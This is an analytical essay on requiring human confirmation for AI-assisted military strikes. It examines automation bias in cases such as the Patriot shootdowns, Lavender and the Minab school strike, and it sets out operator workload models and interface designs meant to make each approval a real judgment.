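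The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. It also found that the crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. Somebody with time to think might have noticed that the label was unlikely, since aircraft usually launch such missiles and Iraq's air force was not flying. But the crew believed a missile was coming at them, and waiting would have been fatal if they were right.

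Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a complicated series of human and machine failures, made worse by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita also put much of the blame on the organisation. They contrast the Army's handling of Patriot, which favoured the system, with the Navy's handling of Aegis, which favoured the human. On this view, operators may defer to a machine because their army has taught them to, and telling them to be more sceptical will not help much if their training and orders stay the same.

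A rule requiring human confirmation for strikes on people would not have covered either shootdown, because the crews thought they were firing at missiles. The accidents are still useful evidence because they show trained soldiers accepting a wrong label when lives depended on it.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used software called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They based the report on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, and the main check was apparently that the target was a man. The report also said the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

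If that is accurate, the check was bound to fail most of the people it should have protected. Confirming that a target is male would reveal the software's mistake if it had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a male teacher or policeman. Officers would miss nearly all mistakes about such men even if they did exactly what the army asked.

The Israeli military denied the central claims, saying it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

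Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin call the early reports of approvals within seconds "likely incorrect". Relying on a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they write that the use of Lavender instead reflected how much confidence in a target Israeli commanders required. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the army's records.

The alternative to automation bias is that officers who approved doubtful targets were following policy, because commanders had decided that a 10% error rate was acceptable. If so, training officers to judge more independently would achieve little unless they were also allowed to apply a stricter standard.

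### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and US intelligence still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

The best public account of how this happened is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too much on the AI in Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff prepare lists of targets. The wrongly classified school was entered into Maven with other potential targets and was among those it recommended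 for the first day.

According to the officials, some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, though it is not clear why. If they checked less carefully as a result, that was an error of omission. For years, satellite pictures had shown the walls separating the school from the base, and by 2018 they also showed play markings on the ground.

Palantir denies that its software was at fault, and a spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. A person familiar with the matter told reporters that Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and has already caught some anomalies. This should help, but it may also give staff more reason to stop checking the intelligence themselves.

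Automation bias was at most one cause among several. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The administration wanted an overwhelming attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the school.

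Armies can also make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after American planners got the location of a Yugoslav military agency wrong and their databases did not show the embassy's new address.

The available reporting does not show that AI alone decided to attack the school (The New Indian Express, *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*). David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The Pentagon had not published its report by then.

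If Petraeus is right, the attack had human approval. A confirmation rule for strikes on people would not have applied, because the target was a building. But the same thing could happen to a person on a list if each reviewer assumes that the software, or somebody earlier in the process, has already checked.

### Whether a weak check is better than none

Some critics think requiring human approval can do more harm than good. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee these algorithms. He argued in 2022 that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore make it easier for governments to justify using flawed software.

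The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure he had little control over, which protects the technology and those responsible for it. A drone operator with ten seconds to approve a target that software chose would fit this description well. After a wrongful strike, the army could blame the person who pressed the button, and the company that made the software could say that a human made the final decision.

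Even the operator who defers to the machine saves 20 people out of 100, so an imperfect check is worth having if the alternative is the same software with no check.

That reply assumes the army would nominate the same people either way. Suppose commanders feel safer using the software because a human approves every strike, so they let it nominate 1,500 people instead of 1,000. If 10% of the nominations are still wrong, the deferential operator rejects 30 of the 150 and leaves 120 wrongful strikes, compared with 100 if the army had used the software on the original scale with no check. In this example, the weak check does net harm once it leads the army to nominate over 25% more people. An operator who catches 70% of the errors would still reduce wrongful strikes overall until nominations had more than tripled.

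The value of a weak check also depends on what would happen without it. If the army would otherwise attack people autonomously, a weak check is probably an improvement. But if a treaty forbids autonomous attacks, the army could attack these people only if a reflexive click were accepted as a human decision. In that case, the weak check makes the 80 wrongful strikes possible.

Elish's objection is a reason to hold more people responsible, not to remove the operator. A commander who gives his staff 20 seconds per target should answer for the mistakes that predictably follow, and so should the officials who bought software without testing how people use it. Threatening to hold only the operator accountable may not make him more careful. In Mosier and colleagues' experiment, telling pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference, although those who personally felt accountable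 checked more and made fewer errors.

Green wants agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. An army could test this in exercises by planting wrong target nominations among correct ones and counting how many of each its operators reject. If they reject both at about the same rate, their approval is no evidence that a target is lawful, and the army should not present it as a safeguard.

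## Workload: how many strikes one operator can judge

The pilot of an FPV drone flies one aircraft towards one target, so he judges one person at a time. Armies would like each operator to supervise many drones. Under a confirmation rule, he would then receive a request whenever any of them found a person. The second condition for protection is that he has time to judge each request. If he falls behind, the third condition is also at risk, because he is tempted to accept the software's label.

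### Fan-out

Researchers call the number of vehicles that one person can manage "fan-out". They estimate it from two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the usual formula:

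FO = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a drone searches for four and a half minutes, on average, before it finds someone, and the operator takes 30 seconds to judge that person. Fan-out is then 4.5 / 0.5 + 1 = 10.

This assumes that the drones conveniently take turns. In practice two may find people at once, or the operator may not notice that a drone needs him. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time (WT) to the formula:

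FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each drone waits a minute on average, fan-out in the example falls from 10 to 4.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the correction on 12 people, most of them officers or officer trainees, who each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Including the time drones spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person can control, by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software helped. Most of the waiting happened because operators hadn't noticed a problem. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in a queue. Predicted fan-out fell by 36% even when the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

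Only three people used each version of the software, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the measured waits are weak evidence about real operations. An army could attach an alarm to each confirmation request, which should reduce the time requests wait unnoticed but would not shorten the queue.

Fan-out also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes a study that predicted much worse performance when one operator controlled more than about five combat drones. The study measured performance by factors such as fuel use, missed targets and delays. An operator could do well on that measure while approving strikes on people who were surrendering.

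### Approvals as a queue

If requests arrive at random, some will arrive while the operator is still judging an earlier one. Suppose each judgment takes 30 seconds on average and one request arrives per minute. The operator is busy half the time, so his load is 50%. The standard formula for a simple queue, in which the length of each judgment also varies randomly, gives the average time from request to decision:

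T = s / (1 − ρ)

Here s is the average time per judgment and ρ is the load. At 50% load, T is 30 / 0.5 = 60 seconds, half of it spent waiting. At 90% load, T is 300 seconds.

During that time the person may surrender or collapse. The table uses two illustrative values for the rate of change r, 0.05 and 0.5 per minute, as in the earlier calculation for weapons in flight. The chance that the person's status has changed by the time of the decision is rT / (1 + rT). This formula allows for some waits being much longer than others.

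| Load | Requests per hour | Average time to decision | Chance of change at 0.05 per minute | Chance of change at 0.5 per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 60 s | 5% | 33% |
| 70% | 84 | 100 s | 8% | 45% |
| 90% | 108 | 300 s | 20% | 71% |
| 95% | 114 | 600 s | 33% | 83% |

When an operator is near full load, six extra requests an hour double the delay. More uniform judgment times would shorten it. At 90% load, the average delay falls to 165 seconds if every judgment takes exactly 30 seconds.

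How much the delay matters depends on what the operator sees when he reaches the request. If the software shows him the image that triggered the request, he is judging the person on what was visible several minutes earlier. Live video avoids most of this problem, but the operator may still start watching too late to have seen the person drop his rifle.

An operator can also clear a backlog by looking less carefully. If he is at 90% load and cuts his time per person from 30 seconds to 15, his load falls to 45% and the average time to decision drops from 300 seconds to 27. This would look like a large improvement to his commander, even though the operator now spends half as long judging each person.

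Average load can hide long waits. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robot learning, calculates that one person helping ten robots would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task, but warns that these averages do not show how long waits can get or how many alerts can coincide. Soldiers tend to appear together. If ten requests arrive at once, each takes 30 seconds to judge, and no more arrive for ten minutes, the average load is 50%, but the last person waits four and a half minutes before the operator looks at him.

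Requests can arrive faster than anyone can judge them. If three arrive each minute and each takes 30 seconds to judge, the operator can examine at most two of every three people. The drones would strike the rest unexamined if he only had a veto, but if they needed his approval, they would not strike them unless he started approving requests without looking.

### What operators had to decide in the trials

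The number of vehicles that one person can supervise varies greatly with the task. In early experiments with simulated robots, the number levelled off at about eight per person, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). In an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, 42 US Navy personnel redirected Tomahawk missiles in flight to urgent new targets. The operators coped with 8 or 12 missiles but did markedly worse with 16. The missiles flew themselves, so the operators only had to match them to targets. Cummings and Mitchell note that performance in several such studies declined once people were busy more than 70% of the time.

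#### Consent and veto with several drones

In experiments published in 2002 and 2004, Ruff and colleagues compared software that needs the operator's consent before acting with software that acts unless the operator vetoes it. According to a summary by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, people controlling up to four drones performed best, understood the situation best and trusted the system most when the software needed their consent. This is encouraging for a confirmation rule, since the extra approvals could have made performance worse.

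Other work found that a veto can help people schedule and carry out tasks for several drones. The results may differ because approving every step helps people keep track of what is happening until there are too many steps. Neither finding shows which arrangement kills fewer people who are hors de combat.

In a study by Dunlap, operators could accept or reject plans proposed by four, six or eight combat drones, or substitute their own. Dunlap found that they had drifted into automatically accepting the proposals, which were usually correct, and that they killed more non-targets when the software did more of the work. The final design allowed four drones per operator. The operators approved wrong strikes that they could have refused, partly because of the deference to machines that other experiments have found.

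#### One commander and a hundred robots

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, report a trial in which a single "swarm commander" deployed 100 ground and air robots at a US Army urban training site. The trial was part of OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but the missions still succeeded.

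In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Julie Adams explained how one commander could supervise many robots. The commander chose "plays", as an American football quarterback does, adjusted them slightly and sent them to many robots at once. The robots navigated on their own, and some could arrange their own replacements when their batteries ran low. The commander watched for problems such as lost communications. Adams did not describe the commander deciding whether any particular person should be attacked.

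She also said that people can supervise more robots if they interact with them less than once every ten minutes. A confirmation rule requires an interaction whenever a robot finds a person, so it limits how many robots one operator can supervise. If each of 100 drones finds one person an hour and each judgment takes 30 seconds, the operator is busy 83% of the time and requests take three minutes on average to be answered. If each drone finds two people an hour, the operator has 100 minutes of judging to do every hour.

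The overloads were short, typically three to five minutes according to Adams. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* gives 3 minutes 35 seconds as the longest in one part of a mission, and 95% of the workload estimates in that part were normal. That is a good result for a commander coordinating robots, but an operator judging one person a minute would judge about five people during a five-minute overload. Overload is also most likely when many drones find people at once.

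*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) notes that fan-out, the number of robots one operator can control, increases when one command goes to several robots, because the operator spends less time on each. Sending twenty drones to search a street this way is sensible. But when one command approves strikes on several people, the operator saves time that would have been spent looking at each person.

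#### Newer swarm research

In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of sudden changes in the number of drones. They showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to report its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. Participants did worse after an increase of eight drones than after no change, and better after a decrease of eight. They reported that the task still felt demanding after small reductions.

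The monitoring task was far simpler than judging a strike, and Hunt and colleagues note that software could do most such monitoring. Their results still suggest that an operator may perform worst just after a second group of drones joins the first. No public trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how many proposed strikes on people one operator can judge well.

### Why people miss rare surrenders

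An operator with plenty of time may still miss a surrender because he rarely sees one. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for target objects in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

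People can miss far more targets when the targets are even rarer. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. The searchers were players looking for illegal items, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

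Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a screening study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers when the cases were mixed into ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare. They missed 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

Suppose one request in 300 concerns someone who is surrendering. An operator at 50% load handles 60 requests an hour, so he would see about one surrender every five hours. About 33 of every 10,000 requests would involve a surrender. Operators would miss about two of these at the 7% miss rate, ten at the 30% rate and 24 if they spotted only 27%.

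The laboratory figures may not apply to drone operators. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that rarity mainly changes how much evidence people want before they say a target is there, rather than how well they can see it. Several studies found the effect only when people learned after each answer whether they were right. Without that feedback, people sorting ambiguous pictures sometimes did the opposite and classed more of them as the rare kind. A drone operator seldom learns that a man he killed was trying to surrender, so he may be less affected than a laboratory volunteer. But if his commanders treat every completed strike as a success, he keeps getting feedback that his approvals were right.

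People already hit by a strike are probably much more likely than others to be incapacitated. An army could have separate operators review requests to strike them again, and those operators would then have good reason to expect to see people they must not attack.

#### Long watches

Attention also fades with time. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed markedly more jumps after the first half-hour. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. The researchers attribute most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention.

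Giving operators very little to do is also risky. At 10% load, an operator spends 54 minutes of every hour waiting, and Cummings and Mitchell warn that boredom can make people lose track of a situation just as overload can. A load of around 50%, with frequent breaks, seems a reasonable starting point for tests.

An army that doubles its operators can shorten the queue and still miss many surrenders, because surrenders remain rare. Researchers have tried having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly, but neither improved detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

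### How many operators a rule would need

The number of operators on duty follows from how many strikes the army wants to approve:

n = E × s / (a × ρ)

E is the number of approved strikes per hour, s is the time per judgment in hours, a is the share of requests that operators approve, and ρ is the load. The approval share matters because operators also spend time on requests they reject, such as those involving farmers, deer or people they decide to spare. The table uses an assumed approval share of one half and rounds the number of operators up to a whole number.

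| Approved strikes per hour | 30 s each, 50% load | 30 s each, 70% load | 2 min each, 50% load | 2 min each, 70% load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 150 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 15 |
| 500 | 17 | 12 | 67 | 48 |

The number of strikes one operator can judge depends most on how long each judgment takes. Thirty seconds may be enough to see that a man is firing a machine gun, but finding out whether someone lying still is unconscious could easily take two minutes or more.

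Sending each request to whichever operator is free speeds up decisions. With five operators at 90% load, a shared queue cuts the average time to decision from 300 seconds to about 76. But the operator may never have seen that stretch of ground before, so some of the time saved should be spent on a longer look.

An army also has to staff for its busiest minutes. At 30 seconds per judgment, thirty approved strikes spread over an hour need one operator, but the same thirty within ten minutes need six operators. With only one, an army that requires confirmation has to delay or forgo most of those strikes.

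Round-the-clock cover requires still more operators. If they alternate half an hour of work with half an hour of rest, in three eight-hour shifts and a five-day week, each post needs 8.4 people (2 × 3 × 7/5). A unit approving 30 strikes an hour, spread evenly, would need about nine people at 30 seconds per judgment, or 34 at two minutes. Those staff are a real cost, but the unit would be approving 720 strikes a day, so the cost does not by itself support the claim that staffing makes confirmation unaffordable.

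## Designing the confirmation step so that it is a judgment

Telling operators to be careful will probably not stop them from following the machine if they tend to do so, but changing the screen and their orders might help. A good confirmation step requires operators to look at the targeted person's current status and form their own view, and leaves them free to refuse.

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) warn in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that a weapon whose user rubber-stamps the machine's choice of target is in effect an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one.

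Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing functions" for measures that interrupt a quick, habitual decision and make people think. Doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose. No published experiment appears to have tested any of the measures below on strikes against people who might be surrendering, so the evidence comes from studies of other subjects, such as meals, book reviews and mammograms.

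### Showing the picture before the label

The simplest measure is to show the operator the live picture before the software's recommendation, with only a plain white ring around the person to show where to look. If the person is already in a red box marked "combatant", the operator starts from that answer and needs a reason to reject it.

A wrong label can mislead even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which made the product look credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The review warns against applying these figures directly to medical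 practice, partly because the researchers simulated the AI.

In a stronger version, the operator gives his own assessment before he sees the label. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they asked.

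When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its advice immediately picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those with a forcing design and 49% for those with no AI. Forcing also reduced the share who followed the wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. If drone operators behaved the same way, forcing would reduce the number of wrong nominations they approved from 64 to 48 in every 100.

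Forcing must also have made participants less accurate when the AI was right, because their accuracy over all the questions was about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). The averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67%. In a strike, the equivalent error is sparing a lawful target, which is usually worth accepting.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives an army no basis for choosing among them. People also tended to like and trust the AI less when they did better at resisting its mistakes. An army that chooses the screen its operators prefer may therefore end up with one that makes them worse at resisting those mistakes.

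#### Later results

Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. This task is closer to confirming a strike than choosing ingredients is, because it also involves judging whether someone is dangerous. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse.

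More encouragingly, the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found little or no automation bias in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies that did find it used online workers who had no stake in the answer. The radiologists are an exception, because they showed the bias on a task from their own jobs.

Answering before seeing the machine's advice is not enough to stop people from deferring to it. Participants in the simulated drone strikes answered first and still usually changed their answers when the robot disagreed. The West Point cadets tested by Kahn and colleagues also answered first, but they changed their answers far less often. Neither experiment included people who saw the advice first, so neither shows how much answering first helped.

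An army could go further by letting the software stop a strike but never reopen a decision not to strike. If the operator first decides to spare the man, a "combatant" label from the software should not prompt him to reconsider. If the operator decides to strike and the software detects a possible surrender, he should have to look again.

Even with the label hidden, the request itself is a clue to how the software classified the person. An operator who sees only people classified as enemies will soon treat every request as a recommendation to strike. The software should therefore also show the operator some people it has classified as ones to spare, without revealing which they are.

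### Explanations that persuade

Having the software explain why it recommends a strike may not help the operator judge the recommendation more accurately. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Their 1,626 participants judged the tone of beer and book reviews or answered law-school admission questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations, even those written by experts, did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the AI's confidence in its answer.

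A confidence score can also be dangerous, because an operator who accepted everything above a fixed threshold would approve the mistakes about which the software was most confident. Of the 90 participants who mentioned using the score, about a quarter had a fixed threshold, and one accepted any answer above 85%.

Explanations can help if they make the AI's answer easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, ran five studies with 731 people and found that overreliance depended on the effort of checking the AI and the reward for doing so. A paragraph about why a man resembles a soldier takes time to read and gives the operator little to check. A replay of the two seconds in which the man picked up a rifle might be useful, if the operator sees it after making their own assessment.

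### Stating a reason

The system could also require the operator to state why he is approving the strike and to confirm that he sees no sign of surrender. He would then have to consider surrender, which he might otherwise overlook. A reason such as "he is firing from the window" describes what a particular man is doing now, whereas "enemy combatant" may only repeat the label already given to him.

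The statement about surrender needs careful wording. An operator looking at a blurred dot can truthfully say that he sees no raised hands, so the screen should first require him to state whether he can see the hands at all. If he can't tell, the strike should not go ahead.

The evidence for this measure is weaker than it looks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted writing, appears to credit Buçinca and colleagues with showing that people rely less on an AI if they must consider why it might be wrong. None of the three designs in Buçinca and colleagues' published results required people to do this.

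Saying a sentence aloud takes perhaps five seconds, but operators may start to recite the same one every time. They may also report what the label led them to expect, like the pilots who remembered evidence that had never appeared, so they should give their reasons before they see the label.

### Minimum viewing times and hourly limits

A minimum viewing time stops an operator from approving a strike after a glance. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, a 30-second wait delayed the AI's advice, so participants could form a view before seeing it. Their results do not support a timer that only locks the approve button while the label is on the screen, because it does not delay the advice. The operator could also spend that time looking at something else.

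The minimum time should be longer for people lying still, who are harder to judge. Defina, the ICRC legal adviser, suggests in Grounded Curiosity that autonomous systems may need to operate at human speed. The army would need more operators and would sometimes lose a lawful target who went indoors before the time was up.

Limiting the number of requests an operator receives per hour would stop a commander from getting more strikes by hurrying his staff. This would work better than limiting approvals, because operators also need time to judge the people they spare. At the 50% load suggested earlier, the limit would be 60 requests an hour if each judgment takes 30 seconds. The minimum viewing time is still necessary, because without it an operator could rush through all 60 in ten minutes. Commanders may also treat the limit as a target, and they will want to lift it during a large attack.

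### Making refusal easy

Doing nothing already counts as refusing under a confirmation rule, but an operator may still feel pressure to approve if refusing means filling in a form or explaining himself to a commander. He should be able to refuse with one press, at any moment and without giving a reason, while approval should take several deliberate steps. If the time for a decision runs out, the system should record a refusal.

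An army must also stop commanders from asking one operator after another until one agrees. If each operator independently rejects 70% of wrong nominations, three operators asked in turn would all reject only about 34% of them (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), so the rest would be approved. Commanders should resubmit a rejected nomination only when there is new information, and the next operator should know that it was rejected.

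Some lawful targets will escape because operators are unsure or inattentive, but an army can reduce the number by watching a person for longer or sending another drone for a better look.

### A second person

Two-person approval requires two operators to agree before a strike. If each independently rejects 70% of wrong nominations, together they reject 91% (1 − 0.3²). If the second usually trusts the first and catches only 20% of the wrong nominations the first misses, together they reject 76%. The second operator should therefore answer without seeing the first one's decision. The earlier finding that searching in pairs did not improve detection of rare targets is another reason to expect less than 91%.

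Requiring two operators to approve each attack would also reject more lawful targets. If each operator independently and wrongly rejects 5% of lawful targets, together they reject almost 10%. Two operators use twice as much operator time, but they add little delay if they work at the same time. A second operator under a different commander may stop the first from killing out of anger. But if both have the same unlawful orders, a second approval adds no protection, as the Apache case near Baghdad showed.

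#### A dissenting reviewer

A dissenting reviewer's job is to argue against the strike. This could help most with lists of names, where the reviewer has hours to look for mistaken identity or outdated intelligence. When the target is one man on a screen, there is rarely time for an argument. A reviewer who objects to everything also soon becomes easy to ignore.

Software could help the operator judge a strike by showing its best evidence against it, such as that the targeted man has not held his rifle for the past minute. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an AI might argue against the user's answer even when its own answer is the same, but they did not test this. In their pilot study, showing evidence for both possible answers led to less overreliance on the AI than showing evidence only for the AI's choice.

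A reviewer also needs the power to stop the attack. In Uruzgan, the analysts in Florida reported children, but the drone crew could play down their report and carry on.

### Inserted test cases

Airport baggage scanners sometimes add a fake weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener then sees a message that it was a test, whether or not he spotted the weapon. This gives screeners practice with something they rarely see and lets managers measure how often they miss it.

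A drone unit could insert recordings of staged surrenders and injuries among real requests. If one real request in 300 involves a surrender and one request in 20 is a test, surrenders make up about 5% of what the operator sees instead of 0.3%. At 60 requests an hour, he would see three tests an hour and reach 100 after about 33 hours at the screen. If he rejected 70 of the 100, the army could estimate his true rejection rate on such tests to within about nine percentage points.

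Testing operators with recordings is riskier here than at an airport, where a screener can open the bag. An operator who thinks that a real person is only a recording may approve the strike less carefully. The army can avoid this by using only recordings of people the operator must spare, so that suspecting a test gives him another reason to refuse. It should also run no tests while a weapon is approaching someone. The recordings must look like the unit's ordinary video, or operators will learn to recognise recordings instead of surrenders.

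### Orders, training and protection for those who refuse

Rules of engagement, an army's orders about when its soldiers may use force, often require "positive identification", which in American practice means reasonable certainty that the target is a lawful military one. A crew can correctly identify a man as an enemy soldier without noticing that he is now unconscious. The rules should therefore require a separate check that he is still in the fight, and a new identification if the crew loses sight of him. They should also say plainly that an operator who is in doubt must refuse confirmation.

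Training should cover how the weapon fails. Boulanin and colleagues report that John Hawley, a US Army specialist in how people work with machines, wants operators to know its limits, how it behaves in its surroundings, how to handle the risks of using it in battle, and what to do in rare and unexpected cases. Without proper training, he writes, the operator is just "a warm body at the system's control station". Drone operators could study recordings in which the software mistook a crutch for a rifle, and repeat the exercise regularly, because unused skills fade.

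Training alone will probably improve operators' judgment less than a better confirmation screen would. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which measures applied at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias did.

Soldiers already have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders, but most refusals would have more ordinary reasons, such as an operator being unable to see someone's hands. An army should forbid commanders to punish good-faith refusals or to count refusals against someone's promotion. Some operators may then refuse nearly everything. Their commander could review the recordings and move them to other work, but disciplining them would teach everyone else to approve.

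### What an interface cannot repair

Nearly all the measures above concern how the user and machine interact, which is one of the three kinds of control in the ICRC and SIPRI scheme. Boulanin and colleagues argue that a human supervisor usually cannot be the only safeguard, and that armies must also limit the weapon and control its environment.

Even a well-designed screen cannot show detail that the camera did not record, or call back a munition that no longer accepts commands. It also cannot do much about a slow link, because the longer commands take to arrive, the less direct control the user has.

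The difficulty of the judgment also depends on the surroundings. In a town, a man with a rifle may be a fighter, a policeman or a shopkeeper guarding his stock, and even a perfect picture may not show which. On a stretch of front that civilians have left, the operator mainly has to decide whether the man is still fighting, which a camera can sometimes show. Clearing the area of civilians makes the judgment much easier, but the operator still has a duty to judge each attack.

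Staffing is a further limit. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula for the number of people needed, by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who studied robots in the field. It adds the number of vehicles, the number of payloads and one safety officer. By this formula, one drone with one payload needs three people, and ten such drones need 21. This is only a rule of thumb, but it requires far more people than one operator supervising a swarm.

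### A worked example: one rifleman

Suppose an attack drone hovers 200 metres from a man with a rifle beside a ruined farmhouse, in an area that civilians have left. Its camera has a 10-degree field of view and produces an image 1,920 pixels wide, so each pixel covers about 1.8 cm at that distance and the man's arm is about five pixels wide. The drone flies at 20 metres per second when it attacks. All the times below are illustrative.

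1. **0 to 20 seconds.** Two operators separately watch live video of the man, with a plain ring around him and a wider view in the corner. The screen shows how old the picture is. The only button is "Do not strike", which stays available throughout.
2. **20 to 30 seconds.** The screen asks four questions: "Is he an enemy fighter, and how do you know?", "Can you see both hands?", "Is he moving or reacting?" and "Is there any sign that he is surrendering, wounded or helpless?" Each operator says his reason aloud and answers "yes", "no" or "can't tell". The request continues only if both answer yes to the first three questions and no to the last.
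3. **30 to 40 seconds.** The software shows its label and its best evidence against a strike. If it detects a possible surrender, the sequence starts again. Otherwise, each operator can approve the approach without seeing the other's choice.
4. **40 to 45 seconds.** The drone flies towards the man. At 43 seconds, when it is 140 metres away, the screen asks, "Strike this man now?" The first operator has two seconds to press "Strike", or the drone turns away.
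5. **45 to 50 seconds.** Either operator can still abort until about 1.5 seconds before impact. If the link fails before the final approval, the drone turns away. If it fails afterwards, the drone may finish an attack that the operator approved at most seven seconds earlier.

The system logs each answer. The two operators together spend about 100 seconds on the strike, over three times the 30 seconds assumed in the earlier staffing example.

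| What goes wrong | Where the sequence could catch it | When it would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The software takes a farmer's hoe for a rifle | Both operators describe what he is holding before they see the label | Both make the same mistake |
| The man has raised his hands | The first 20 seconds, and the second and fourth questions | A wall hides him, or the operators aren't looking |
| He is unconscious | The third question | He twitches, and both take this for a reaction |
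| He is a policeman with a rifle | The first question, if the operators know about local police | They know only what the picture shows |
| An operator recites his answers without looking | The other operator, or later an inserted test | Both do it |
| The man surrenders during the approach | The final approval, or an abort | He surrenders in the last 1.5 seconds, or after the link fails |
| The drone switches to another man | The ring moves, and an operator aborts | The switch comes too late to abort |
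| Commanders have ordered that nobody be spared | An operator refuses despite the order | Both operators obey |

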